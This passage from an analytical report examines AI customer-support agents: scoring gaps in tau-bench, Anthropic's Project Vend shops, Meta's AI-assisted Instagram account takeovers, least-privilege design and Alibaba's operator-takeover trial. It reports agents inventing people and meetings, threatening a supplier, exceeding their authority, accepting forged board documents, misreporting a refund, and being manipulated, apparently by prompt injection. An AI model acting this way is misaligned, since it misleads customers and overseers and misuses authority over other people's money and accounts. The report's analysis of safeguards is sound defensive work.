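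The same study casts doubt on using simulations to decide which tasks need a human operator. On tasks that the agent had never solved with a simulated customer, it succeeded with 31% of American participants. On tasks that it had solved in three of five simulated runs, it succeeded with 39%. Part of the gap between simulated and real results is probably chance, because the researchers chose the tasks based on only five simulated runs. Even so, a shop that used such runs to divide disputes between the agent and human operators would assign some of them wrongly.

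Neither study used real customers. The participants were playing a role and had no money at stake, whereas someone who has really lost £240 may be more persistent or more careful. Zhou and colleagues also used the original tasks, including the faulty ones. Their comparison is still informative because the people and the models had the same tasks and the same agent, but 63.6% is not an estimate of how often the agent would succeed in a real company.

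People's judgements of success also differed from the scoring program's results. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants considered a third of the passed conversations unsuccessful or only partly successful, and they considered 71% of the failed conversations successful. The participants were not necessarily right, since a customer who gets a refund that the rules forbid will probably be pleased. Customers' ratings, such as those Alibaba collected in a field experiment, can reveal bad service but are a poor check on whether the agent kept to the rules.

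### What a correct database hides

The scoring program checks only the final database and the required figures. Yao and colleagues therefore call a correct result necessary but possibly not sufficient for success. They give the example of an agent that returns an item without the customer's explicit consent, which the rules require. If the customer would have agreed anyway, the database ends up the same as if the agent had asked.

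The test can also miss a breach of privacy. The retail rules require the agent to verify every customer's identity by email address, or by name and postcode. Looking up an order doesn't change the database, so an agent could give a caller a stranger's address and still pass.

The tests can also miss false statements, because these don't appear in the database. An agent might promise a refund within two days when the rules say five to seven, or tell a customer that she has no right to complain. An agent could also change a delivery address by mistake and then change it back. This does no harm in the simulation, but a real shop might have shipped the parcel to the wrong address in the meantime.

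When the correct answer is a refusal, an agent can often pass by doing nothing, even if it is rude, gives the wrong reason or needlessly transfers the customer to a human operator. The test doesn't penalize such transfers, but at a real support desk, an agent that transferred every awkward case would leave the operators with less time for the cases that need them.

The test's largest gap is that it treats the company's rules and records as correct. Under the airline's rules, the agent should offer compensation for a cancelled flight only if the customer complains and asks for it, so an agent passes if it says nothing to a passenger who qualifies but doesn't ask. An agent that refused to refund the coffee machine would also pass, because the answer key would be based on the carrier's record and the correct result would be an unchanged database.

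## Anthropic's shop experiment: what tools and procedures changed

τ-bench tests different models with the same rules and tools. An organisation that deploys an agent can also change its tools, make it follow procedures or put a second agent in charge of it. Anthropic tried all three in Project Vend, in which a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop lost money at first and later had few loss-making weeks, but by then Anthropic had also replaced the model.

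### How the shop worked

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes the first phase. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad where customers paid. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month under the nickname Claudius. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

The agent chose what to stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers. It could search the web, send emails, change prices in the checkout system and keep notes. It needed the notes because the shop's full history would not fit into its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. The customers were Anthropic employees, who wrote to the agent on Slack.

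People did all the physical work. The agent could email Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, to have its employees restock or inspect the fridge for an hourly fee. These employees also played the wholesaler without telling the agent, and its emails never reached a company outside the experiment. The first phase therefore tested the agent's dealings with customers more realistically than its dealings with suppliers.

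### Why the shop lost money

The agent did some things well. It quickly found suppliers for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, started taking pre-orders after an employee suggested it, and refused to explain how to make harmful substances. But when an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others wanted one too, the agent bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. This caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

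Anthropic puts many of the mistakes down to missing tools and weak instructions, and expects better models to help as well. The failures differ in what would have prevented them:

| What the agent did | What it probably lacked |
|---|---|
| Quoted prices for metal cubes without any research and sold them at a loss | Information about its costs, and a required check before quoting |
| Told customers to pay into an account that it had invented | Payment details supplied by software |
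| Passed up $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online | A procedure for comparing an offer with the cost |
| Charged $3.00 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where staff got it free, even after a customer pointed this out | Ability, since it had the relevant fact |
| Handed out discount codes and gave away goods, including a tungsten cube | A limit on discounts |
| Announced the end of discount codes and brought them back within days | A lasting record of the decision, or a limit |
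| Told customers that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer | Ability |

An agent can agree to stop doing something and then start again, as happened with the shop's discounts. An employee asked why the shop gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. The agent called this an excellent point and later announced simpler prices without discount codes, but it soon offered codes again. A checkout system that rejected the codes would have prevented the discounts regardless of what the agent wrote or forgot.

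No limit in the checkout system would have prevented what happened on 31 March and 1 April 2025. On 31 March, the agent described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee corrected it, the agent threatened to find another restocking service and wrote that it had signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to make deliveries in a blue blazer and red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then made a note of a meeting with that team, which never took place, and explained its behavior as an April Fool's joke.

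Anthropic does not know what caused this. The set-up gave the agent some false information, for example that Slack messages were emails, but most people would not respond to that by inventing a colleague. Of all the failures, this one is the best evidence that an organisation also needs a sound model. People noticed it within hours because the customers worked for an AI company and knew they were dealing with an AI agent.

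### New tools, a required check and a manager

Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025), came out in December. The shop had moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and had added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Anthropic did not train the models as shopkeepers or add any special defences against manipulation.

Several new tools addressed specific failures from the first phase. The inventory system showed what each item had cost. Customer relationship management software tracked orders, customers and suppliers. The agent could compare prices in a web browser, set itself reminders and create payment links, which let it collect a customer's money before ordering anything. It still could not pay for purchases, so it had to go through a person each time.

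Anthropic counts a required check among the changes that helped most. When a customer asked for a new product, the agent now had to research the price and delivery time before quoting either. This was only a written instruction that the software did not enforce, but the agent's quotes became more realistic, with higher prices and longer delivery times. The check applies the coal researchers' rule about variances to a sales desk, because the agent catches a bad price before the customer accepts it. A shop that handles refund disputes could similarly require its agent to look up where the driver left a parcel before refusing a claim.

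A second agent, named Seymour Cash, became the shopkeeper agent's chief executive. It set sales targets, and the shopkeeper needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but the number of refunds tripled and the number of store credits doubled. Each refund or credit gave up the whole price, so the fall in discounts alone made the new manager look stricter than it was.

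The manager agent refused over a hundred requests for leniency towards customers, but it approved about eight times as many. Some of those requests may have been reasonable. Still, Anthropic suspects that the business started to make money despite the manager. In one message, the manager gave a revenue target of $15,000, revenue so far of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. Some nights the two agents wrote to each other until morning about "eternal transcendence", and Anthropic needed firmer instructions to stop them.

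The two agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic says they shared many blind spots. Reid and colleagues warn that copies of a model do this. The manager had a different title and instructions from the shopkeeper, but it was inclined to be generous for the same reasons.

A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered custom clothing and other branded goods, many of which made a decent profit. Anthropic attributes this partly to the clear division of work, which left the shopkeeper to concentrate on food and drink. An agent with a narrow role has fewer kinds of decision to get wrong. Clothius even made money on some tungsten cubes, although this became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser engraver.

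### Customers who talk an agent round

The second-phase agents were much better at honest business but remained easy to manipulate. One engineer offered to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The manager agent proposed a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, and the shopkeeper saw no problem either. Then another employee told them that a 1958 US law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts.

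When an employee reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. While employees were voting on a name for the manager agent, one of them persuaded the shopkeeper, without any evidence, that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg". The shopkeeper ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir was the company's new chief executive, and the people running the project had to step in.

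Anthropic suspects that many of these problems come from training models to be helpful, which leads them to do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice". That is plausible. The same willingness to please makes an agent pleasant to deal with and quick to adopt good suggestions, such as the pre-orders. Training it to distrust everyone would hurt honest customers, including the one whose coffee machine never arrived.

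Anthropic's employees eventually grew tired of these games, so the company looked for new people to play against the agent. WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025) reports that Anthropic lent a machine to journalists at the *Wall Street Journal*, who tested the set-ups from both phases. According to the *Journal*'s account, quoted in NextDraft's *Bottom of the News*, the agent gave away nearly all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5 that reporters had talked it into buying for "marketing purposes". It also ordered a live fish, and the business lost hundreds of dollars.

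Reporters got past the manager agent at the newsroom's shop with a forged document. In it, the company's board suspended the manager's power to approve decisions and stopped all sales for profit. The manager accepted the document after some discussion with the shopkeeper, and everything in the shop was free again.

A minimum price in the checkout system would have protected the stock, but it wouldn't have helped the agent check whether a board had met. For that, the organisation deploying the agent has to send its orders through a channel that customers can't write to, and the agent has to treat everything else as an unproven claim. Anthropic's employees and the reporters were trying to break the shop, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how often ordinary customers would try. But customers of a real business would have more to gain than free snacks, and anyone who finds a trick that works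 can publish it.

Later agents may be harder to fool. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes a test in which about 25 journalists at *Fortune* ordered conference supplies from another Andon Labs agent. It refused requests for firearms and marijuana, and rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper claiming official approval for a request. This is limited evidence, because the agent may have objected to the goods without noticing the forgery, and even the first shopkeeper had refused to sell sensitive items.

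### What the before-and-after comparison cannot separate

Anthropic's conclusion about the required check has some support besides the profits. The check was meant to make quotes more realistic, and higher prices and longer waits are what one would expect if it worked. But a newer model might have quoted more carefully without the check, and nobody reported testing that.

The difficulty can be stated exactly. Let *Y*(*m*, *s*) be the shop's average weekly profit, where *m* is 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, and *s* is 0 for the old set-up and 1 for the new one. Project Vend provides an estimate of only one difference, *Y*(1,1) − *Y*(0,0), which is the sum of three unknown effects:

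- the new model alone: *Y*(1,0) − *Y*(0,0)
- the new set-up alone: *Y*(0,1) − *Y*(0,0)
- the extra effect of combining them: *Y*(1,1) − *Y*(1,0) − *Y*(0,1) + *Y*(0,0)

Suppose a shop adopts a new model and new procedures, and goes from losing $50 a week to earning $100 (the figures are invented). The new model alone may account for the entire $150, in which case the procedures added nothing. Or each change alone may be worth only $20, and the other $110 may come from combining them, because a required check is of little use until a model reliably carries it out. In the second case, a company that bought the new model but skipped the procedures would still lose $30 a week.

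This still leaves out the extra locations and the customers, who were putting less pressure on the agent by the end. Anthropic kept changing the set-up and says there was no clean break between the phases. The newsroom trial helps a little because the same group of people used both set-ups, but the reporters could use what they had learned from one against the other.

A trial that could separate the effect of the model from that of the set-up would run all four combinations at the same time, in offices chosen at random. Each shop would start with the same money and get the same help from people. The researchers would need several offices for each combination, because customers share their tricks and conversations at one shop are therefore not independent results. Besides measuring profit, they would count prices below cost, invented facts, broken promises and the times a person had to step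 in. They could then remove the price check and the manager agent separately to find out what each contributed.

This experiment would be larger than Project Vend but not unrealistic. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counted seven machines at AI companies and related firms, with six language models, more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. Seven machines would be too few to assign two to each combination. Researchers could also run Andon Labs' simulated version, Vending-Bench, many times at little cost. But Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers are easier to serve than people, and they would probably be easier to refuse as well.

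Anthropic has since run an experiment that varied the model while the set-up stayed the same. *Project Deal* (2026) reports that in December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents trade their belongings for them, with a budget of $100 each. Claude first interviewed the participants about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then bargained without consulting anyone. In the market where participants actually exchanged the goods, the agents agreed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

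Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, all the agents used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In these mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals on average. Across all four runs, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and paid $2.45 less when buying, while the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

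Participants hardly noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. A company that relied on satisfaction surveys could therefore give its customers a weaker agent and receive no complaints.

So the model matters even if nothing else changes, but Project Deal can't show whether it matters more than procedures. Anthropic found that instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once it accounted for what sellers had asked for. But the participants chose these instructions themselves, and telling an agent to be tough is quite different from making it look up a cost before it names a price.

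### Larger shops in 2026

Andon Labs has moved on to businesses with employees, rent and inspectors. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Lichtenberg in June 2026 that, after a year of running vending machines, he doubted that humans could do much better. His company now offers the software behind its shops to other businesses, so he has an interest in the matter. He also said that agents do best in simple operations. In the *Fortune* test, the agent couldn't handle dozens of simultaneous requests. It lost track of several orders, recorded goods as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before the conference.

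The company's largest test is Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco that opened on 1 April 2026. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) puts the rent at $7,500 a month. The agent, Luna, received $100,000 and a company credit card, and hired two employees. NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* reported a loss of $13,000 in the first month. Luna had ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then put them on sale. The shop had also closed for three days because Luna had failed to schedule anyone.

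By September, the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). SFGate blamed the cost of running the model, which far exceeded the shop's revenue. Five months' rent would come to $37,500, if Andon Labs charges it to the shop. There was no similar shop with a human manager, so we can't tell from the loss how much worse the agent is than a person. One of the clerks described his job as "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist.

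A Stockholm café managed by an agent based on Google's Gemini model has had similar trouble. Daily Sabah reported that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales since mid-April but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, much of which had gone on one-off costs. Willison (2026) relates in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that the agent ordered 120 eggs, though the café has no stove, and 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Newser quotes Petersson's explanation that the agent forgets earlier orders once they drop out of its context window. That would explain duplicate orders, but the agent seems to have ordered the eggs because it didn't ask what the kitchen could cook.

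The gift shop's agent also lost track of an attendance policy it had written months earlier. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that an employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and the agent kept responding with warnings and extra training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was still suitable.

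In Project Vend, every request for a new product triggered the price check. The gift shop's agent apparently had no similar prompt to open its attendance policy when somebody was late. A company that wants an agent to follow a procedure should therefore have software bring it up at the right moment, because the agent may not remember it. People at Andon Labs reviewed the agent's recommendation and dismissed the employee themselves. The lab formally employs everyone who works in the shop, so that nobody's livelihood depends on the agent's judgement alone.

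## Meta's account-support assistant: what an agent is allowed to do

Andon Labs left the final decision on a dismissal to people. Meta gave its customer-support agent more authority, including a part in deciding who gets back into a locked account. In spring 2026, people used Meta's AI support to take over Instagram accounts they did not own. Meta told US authorities that this might have affected up to 20,225 users.

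### Why Meta automated account recovery

Meta needed to improve its support for people who had lost their accounts. NAAG's *Policy Letter to Meta on Account Takeover* (2024), sent by US state attorneys general, describes users who could not get an answer from the company. The New York attorney general's office received 73 complaints about account takeovers on Meta's platforms in 2019 and 783 in 2023. One business owner complained that Meta "categorically does not respond to letters".

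In *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), Meta acknowledged that its support "hasn't always met expectations" and announced that it was testing an AI assistant. Three months later, Meta (2026) introduced the assistant in most of its markets as a tool that would resolve account problems "from start to finish" and typically reply in under five seconds. The assistant also began to help people who could not log in to Facebook or Instagram, at first only in selected cases in the United States and Canada.

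According to Meta's product page, *Customer support*, the assistant can reset a password, help a user regain access, change contact information and set up two-factor authentication, which requires a code from the user's phone as well as the password. Meta offered most of these actions on Facebook first and promised them for Instagram later.

An agent that can change a user's password, email address or phone number has an unusual kind of authority, because it can change who will pass the next identity check. Instagram's staff have never met its users, so the company treats whoever knows the password as the owner. If the password is lost, it relies on whoever can read messages sent to the email address or phone number on file. If the agent wrongly replaces those contact details with a thief's, the thief may then be able to pass every later check, whereas a wrong refund costs a shop money only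 once.

### What became public in June 2026

The first report, 404 Media's *Hackers simply asked Meta AI to give them access* on 1 June, linked the assistant to takeovers of accounts belonging to the Obama White House, the beauty retailer Sephora and the US Space Force's chief master sergeant. Victims said they had no way to escalate their problem to a person. According to Krebs on Security (2026), someone had briefly defaced the White House and Space Force accounts with pro-Iranian images.

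Official figures followed within days. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) gives a total of 20,225 people and dates the breach to 17 April, more than six weeks before Meta discovered it on 31 May. Meta says in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, that it counted users who had no two-factor authentication, whose password someone had reset through the support tool and whose account an unauthorised person had probably entered. It calls the figure an upper bound because some of the people who reset the passwords may have been the accounts' real owners.

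Meta attributes the failure to a bug in separate code, which kept the system from checking that the requester's email address belonged to the account. "The tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended," Meta wrote in the letter. Whoever got in could have read private messages, dates of birth and contact details. Meta does not know what, if anything, they read.

On the day of the discovery, Meta switched off the tool and cancelled the password links it had sent. It also made everyone with a potentially affected account prove their identity again. It promised to fix the missing check before relaunching the tool, and it is reviewing similar recovery procedures on its other platforms. It is unclear whether the tool has returned.

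Several other points remain unconfirmed:

- Meta disputes that the White House account was taken in this way, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. It does confirm that someone hacked the account.
- Users reported further takeovers the day after Meta declared the problem fixed. These may have been new cases or late discoveries of old ones.
- Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* cites a claim that people had discussed the flaw online since March, before the date in the Maine notice. It also cites researchers who believed that two-factor authentication offered no protection, which contradicts both Meta's letter and the hackers' own account in Krebs on Security.
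- Meta's letter calls the tool High Touch Support and does not explain how it relates to the assistant launched in March. The press treats them as the same product.

### Would a more capable model have been enough?

If Meta's explanation is complete, the software behind the agent should have compared two email addresses and rejected the request when they differed. A more capable model could have caught the error only if it had access to the address on file and made the comparison itself. Without that address, it would have had little evidence to distinguish an owner from a thief, because both say they are locked out.

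Meta may well be right that the tool worked properly, but that claim covers only one component. Kroll and colleagues make the same point about benchmark results. The whole process let strangers into accounts, and it makes no difference to an owner who lost her account which piece of code was responsible.

Outside experts saw a different failure. Khaleej Times' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026), which draws on Reuters interviews, reports that they classed the attack as prompt injection, in which someone writes text that leads a model to act against its instructions. These experts did not have access to Meta's system. If they are right, a better model would have resisted more often, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts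 is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

An agent that gives in to one attempt in a thousand would look excellent in a test, but over a thousand attempts, the chance that it gives in at least once is 63%. By contrast, a working check that compares two addresses returns the same result however persuasive the message is.

The experts' diagnosis and Meta's therefore lead to much the same remedy. "The model was given privileged actions without privileged access controls," said Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift. Engin Kirda, a professor at Northeastern University, said that scammers who used to target people now target agents.

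Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, points out that attackers also talk human support staff into giving away accounts. The Next Web argues that a human employee would have verified the caller's identity, but this depends on the procedure and on whether the employee's software lets her skip it.

People could also have done this at the same scale. The total of 20,225 accounts in 44 days is about 460 a day. If each case took ten minutes, ten clerks could have handed over that many accounts, as long as their screens lacked the same check. But clerks who share an office might have noticed a run of odd requests and mentioned it to each other. An agent's separate conversations don't reveal such a pattern unless the company has software that compares them.

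### Authority and least privilege

Security researchers call a program a confused deputy if someone with less authority gets it to misuse its authority for them. A support agent is an obvious candidate because it can act on any customer's account, while the person in the chat has a right to at most one.

The classical remedy is least privilege, which means giving each program only the authority that its task requires. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, applies this to agents by requiring that authority shrink each time somebody delegates it. An agent acting for a customer may then do only what both of them may do:

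authority in this conversation = agent's authority ∩ customer's authority.

At the online shop, the agent can refund any order, but the customer can claim refunds only on her own. During her chat, the payment system should therefore accept refund requests only for her orders. A thief who convinces the agent that he deserves a refund on her order would still get no refund, because his login doesn't cover that order.

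Account recovery is harder because someone who can't log in has not yet proved a right to anything. The overlap is almost empty, and the only action the agent should be able to take is starting an identity check. The agent can explain the procedure and help a confused user through it, but the result has to come from software that the agent cannot overrule. That software should grant only the authority that the proof justifies. For example, proof that a user controls the email address on file justifies sending a password link to that address and nowhere else.

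Under this rule, honest people who have lost both their password and their old email address will also fail the check, though they need account recovery most. If Meta is right that some of the 20,225 were real owners, the missing check may have let a few of them back in. A company that adds the check therefore needs to give these people another way to prove who they are.

### Six kinds of limit, from weakest to strongest

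One way to rank the limits on an agent is by what a dishonest person needs besides a persuasive message.

**Written instructions** require no work beyond writing them. The instruction "never send a password link to a new address" would prevent most careless errors. The price check in Project Vend was also only an instruction, and it made the agent's quotes more realistic. Such instructions fail when the model misreads the situation or believes a false story. They have little effect on honest customers unless the agent applies them too broadly and turns away people it should help.

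**A second model that checks the first** catches the first model's chance errors but misses errors they share, so a dishonest person may not find it much harder to get past both. In Project Vend, the manager agent accepted the same forged document as the shopkeeper. The checker is more useful if it has different evidence. Meta says that another of its AI systems stopped an account takeover by detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. This is a single success from early tests, and Meta doesn't report how often the system stopped real owners, who could easily be mistaken for thieves if they changed their passwords on holiday.

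**Permissions tied to the verified customer** keep the agent from touching other people's accounts, even if it is misled or mistaken. To get into a victim's account, a dishonest person needs the victim's login or another accepted proof. These permissions don't help if a thief has stolen the login, or if the customer is dishonest about her own order. They add almost no effort for customers who are already logged in. The check that Meta says was missing is of this kind, so the company had planned a fairly strong limit but failed to make it work.

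**Confirmation through a separate channel** requires the person making a request to control something outside the conversation, such as the account holder's phone. Meta's letter indicates that a reset password was not enough to enter accounts with two-factor authentication. This protection fails if the agent can also replace the second channel, for example by changing both the email address and the phone number in one conversation. Preventing the agent from doing so causes trouble for honest customers who lose a phone or change their number when they move abroad.

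**Reversible or delayed actions** give the victim time to notice an attack and stop or undo it. Infobae's *Cómo recuperar una cuenta de Instagram hackeada* (2026) explains that when someone changes the email address of an Instagram account, the company may send the owner a message that lets her undo the change. That can return the account, but a stranger may already have read her private messages. Delaying access therefore protects information better than reversing the change afterwards.

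However, a delay protects whoever currently holds the account, and that may be the thief. If so, a three-day wait gives him three more days of control. The company can avoid this by freezing the account for both sides until it knows who the owner is, but a small business that sells through Instagram would then lose three days of trade.

**Human approval** means that a dishonest person has to deceive an operator, who can ask for new evidence, such as an old invoice, or phone the customer. She can also recognise a trick that the software's developers didn't foresee. But if she sees only the agent's summary, she may approve a convincing lie. Alibaba's field experiment examines how well operators do when they take over a case. Honest customers have to wait for approval, and some never reach a person. Karadeglija (2026), in *Toronto woman says Meta won't let her talk to a human*, reports the case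 of Jasmine Ault, who says that Meta closed her accounts without warning and that she could appeal only to chatbots. In March, Meta had promised that people would keep a key role in such appeals.

The ranking is only a rule of thumb. For example, an operator who approves two hundred cases a day without opening them is a weaker limit than code that compares two addresses. A company can also combine the limits, as Instagram does. According to Infobae, a locked-out user whose account contains photos of her may have to record a video of her face, and she has no access while Instagram reviews it. Anyone who refuses may not get the account back. This is slow and intrusive, but it gives an owner who has lost her old email address another way to prove the account is hers.

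### Limits on effects instead of single actions

All six limits can fail if the company applies them to one action at a time. Suppose a shop lets its agent grant credits of up to $100 and requires an operator's approval above that. A customer complains five times in a week and asks for $90 each time. Each request is under the limit, so the agent grants $450 in total without anyone having looked at the case.

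A limit on the cumulative effect catches this. Let *S* be the credit that the customer has received in the past 30 days and *x* the amount of the new request. The agent may act alone only if

*S* + *x* ≤ $100.

The first request brings the total to 0 + 90 = $90 and passes. The second would bring it to 90 + 90 = $180, so it goes to an operator. At that point the shop has paid out $90.

If the shop's total counts credits but not refunds or free replacements, the agent can give away the same value in another form, as happened in Project Vend when refunds rose while discounts fell. If each customer account has its own total, someone with five accounts can still collect $450, so the shop might also keep a total for each payment card or delivery address, and another for everything the agent grants in a day.

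If all five requests arrive at once, the software may read *S* = 0 for each and approve them all. It therefore has to reserve the money for one request before it checks the next.

The cap on payments also affects honest customers. A woman furnishing a flat who receives five damaged lamps will have to wait for an operator from the second lamp on. The shop could set a higher limit for long-standing customers, which would help her but make old accounts more valuable to thieves. Nor does the cap limit what the agent promises in the chat, and in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's words.

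Much existing permission software isn't built for running totals. Tallam argues that it evaluates each request separately, with no memory of the session, and can only approve or refuse. An agent that has just read confidential records may need to be blocked from emailing outsiders, even though either action is harmless alone. Tallam proposes six further responses: pause, escalate, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the request, defer it, or roll back something already done. On the second $90 request, the software could offer the remaining $10 immediately and pass the rest to an operator. The proposal is plausible but largely untested. Tallam measured the decision-making core, which took less than ten microseconds per decision, but has not tested the full system on a benchmark with live agents.

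The effect that matters for an Instagram account is a change of control. A user may have good reasons to replace her email address, phone number or password. But if somebody replaces all three within a day, the previous owner can no longer prove that the account is hers, so the company could require stronger proof for all three changes together than for any one of them. Meta gave an example based on the same idea in the post that launched the support assistant, describing a takeover that its other system stopped.

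A simpler check, counting the password links sent to addresses that did not belong to the account, might have exposed the Instagram breach early. If Meta's description is right, that count should always have been zero. A separate program could have compared each link's destination with the company's records and raised an alarm at the first mismatch. Meta discovered the problem 44 days after the date in the Maine notice. The program would have to be independent of the code that sends the links, since a bug they shared would cause both to miss the mismatch.

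### What practitioners say about adjustable autonomy

Companies rarely want to give an agent the same freedom in every task. *Agentic Business Process Management* (Vu, Klievtsova and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 people who manage or automate business processes. The participants recommended adjustable autonomy, with agents free to do low-risk work such as preparing data but restricted in high-risk work such as changing systems and messaging outsiders. One participant said, "It shouldn't make changes in source systems or install new apps autonomously." They also advised starting with simple tasks and giving the agent more freedom as trust grows.

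Participants wanted records that would let a company trace and reverse what an agent had done. One would accept a note of the decision for routine cases but wanted to see more of the reasoning as tasks became more complex. Another compared the agent to an employee and said both would need the same framework of rules.

These are expectations, because none of the 22 people had practical experience with such agents and only 10 knew the term "agentic AI". Most came from selected multinational companies. Vu and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

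The Meta case shows where the advice needs more detail. Password resets are among the most routine support tasks, and the participants named user administration among the tasks they would give to an agent. Yet someone can lose her account through a wrong reset. A company should therefore decide what an agent may do on its own by considering the worst effect of an action and how easily the company can undo it, even if the task is simple and common.

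A gradual rollout can still leave security problems undetected. Meta started its login help with selected cases in two countries, and its launch announcement reported that most users who had given feedback on the assistant were satisfied. But weeks of good results with honest users reveal little about how an agent will respond to thieves, and satisfaction ratings would not have exposed thefts, because a successful thief would have been satisfied too. Before it gives an agent more authority, a company can pay testers to try to obtain accounts that they don't own. They should test the agent together with the software behind it, because a test of the model alone could have missed the bug that Meta describes.

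## Alibaba's field experiment: when a person takes over from the agent

A company that lets an agent act alone often keeps an employee ready to take over. This protects customers only if the employee notices in time that a case is going wrong and can still fix it. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, tested this arrangement on real customers of its Taobao marketplace in August 2024. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026) reports that chats with the agent were shorter but got lower ratings, and that takeovers worked much better for some problems than for others.

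### How the operators supervised the agent

Taobao's human operators were remote gig workers who typically had three chats open at once. A simple chatbot sorted the enquiries first and passed on those it couldn't resolve. Software then labelled each remaining chat as suitable for the agent or not. Only 5.8% were suitable, and these were standard problems for which the company already had decision trees for staff to follow.

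Alibaba randomly assigned 302 operators to supervise the agent and 345 to work without it. Neither group had the agent for the first two weeks of August, and only the supervising group had it from 15 to 31 August. The 647 operators handled 680,676 chats. The agent wrote to customers itself, whereas in many earlier trials the AI only advised staff.

Each of the agent's chats had a designated operator, who could watch it in a separate window while she handled her ordinary chats. One monitoring program scanned the customer's messages for frustration, and another checked whether the request had moved beyond what the agent could do. Either program could trigger an escalation, and the operator could also take over at any time. In either case, she then handled the chat until it ended.

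In one chat that Wang and colleagues reproduce, a customer had paid 653 for an order and got only 598 back. The agent checked the refund and said it had gone through without any problem. An operator took over after three exchanges, found that the refund had left out a service fee, and returned the rest.

The operators' pay depended on the number of chats. For ordinary chats, Alibaba multiplied this pay by a quality bonus. For chats suitable for the agent, Wang and colleagues mention only payment by volume, which was the same whether the agent or a person did the work. If no bonus applied to those chats, an operator with several chats open had a financial reason to focus on the ordinary ones.

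### Shorter chats and lower ratings

To estimate the agent's effect, Wang and colleagues compared how much each group changed between the first and second halves of the month:

effect = (change among supervising operators) − (change among the others).

This removes any fixed difference between the groups, and anything that affected both, such as a sale. The full calculation also adjusts for each operator's workload and mix of customers.

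| | All chats | Suitable for the agent | Other chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of chat | −3.1% | −15.5% | −1.8% |
| Customers who came back about the same problem within a week (percentage points) | +0.3, not significant | +2.3, not significant | +0.2, not significant |
| Rating, from 1 to 5 | +0.055, not significant | −0.412 | +0.091 |

The percentages differ slightly from those in the paper because Wang and colleagues analysed the logarithm of chat length and read the coefficients directly as percentages. A coefficient *b* means a change of e^*b* − 1, so a coefficient of −0.168 means chats were 15.5% shorter, not 16.8%. The error is small here but becomes serious for larger coefficients.

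A fall of 0.412 is large on a five-point scale, but it hardly shows in the average for all chats because only 5.8% of them were suitable for the agent. Weighting the two kinds of chat by their shares gives 0.058 × (−0.412) + 0.942 × 0.091, or about +0.06, which is close to the measured +0.055. A manager who looked only at the overall rating would miss the lower ratings from one customer in seventeen.

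If Alibaba gave the agent more work and both effects stayed the same, the average rating would start to fall once the agent handled about 18% of chats. The effects would probably change, since the additional problems would be harder and newer agents are better, but the calculation shows why finding no harm to the average in a small trial is weak evidence that a large rollout would be harmless.

Wang and colleagues are a bit too confident in concluding that the agent had little effect on whether customers' problems were solved. About 43% of all chats led to another contact within a week, and the data are compatible with that rate being up to five percentage points higher in the agent's chats. When the researchers repeated the analysis by hour instead of by day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant. Repeat contact also doesn't measure resolution very well, because a customer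 who has given up doesn't contact the company again.

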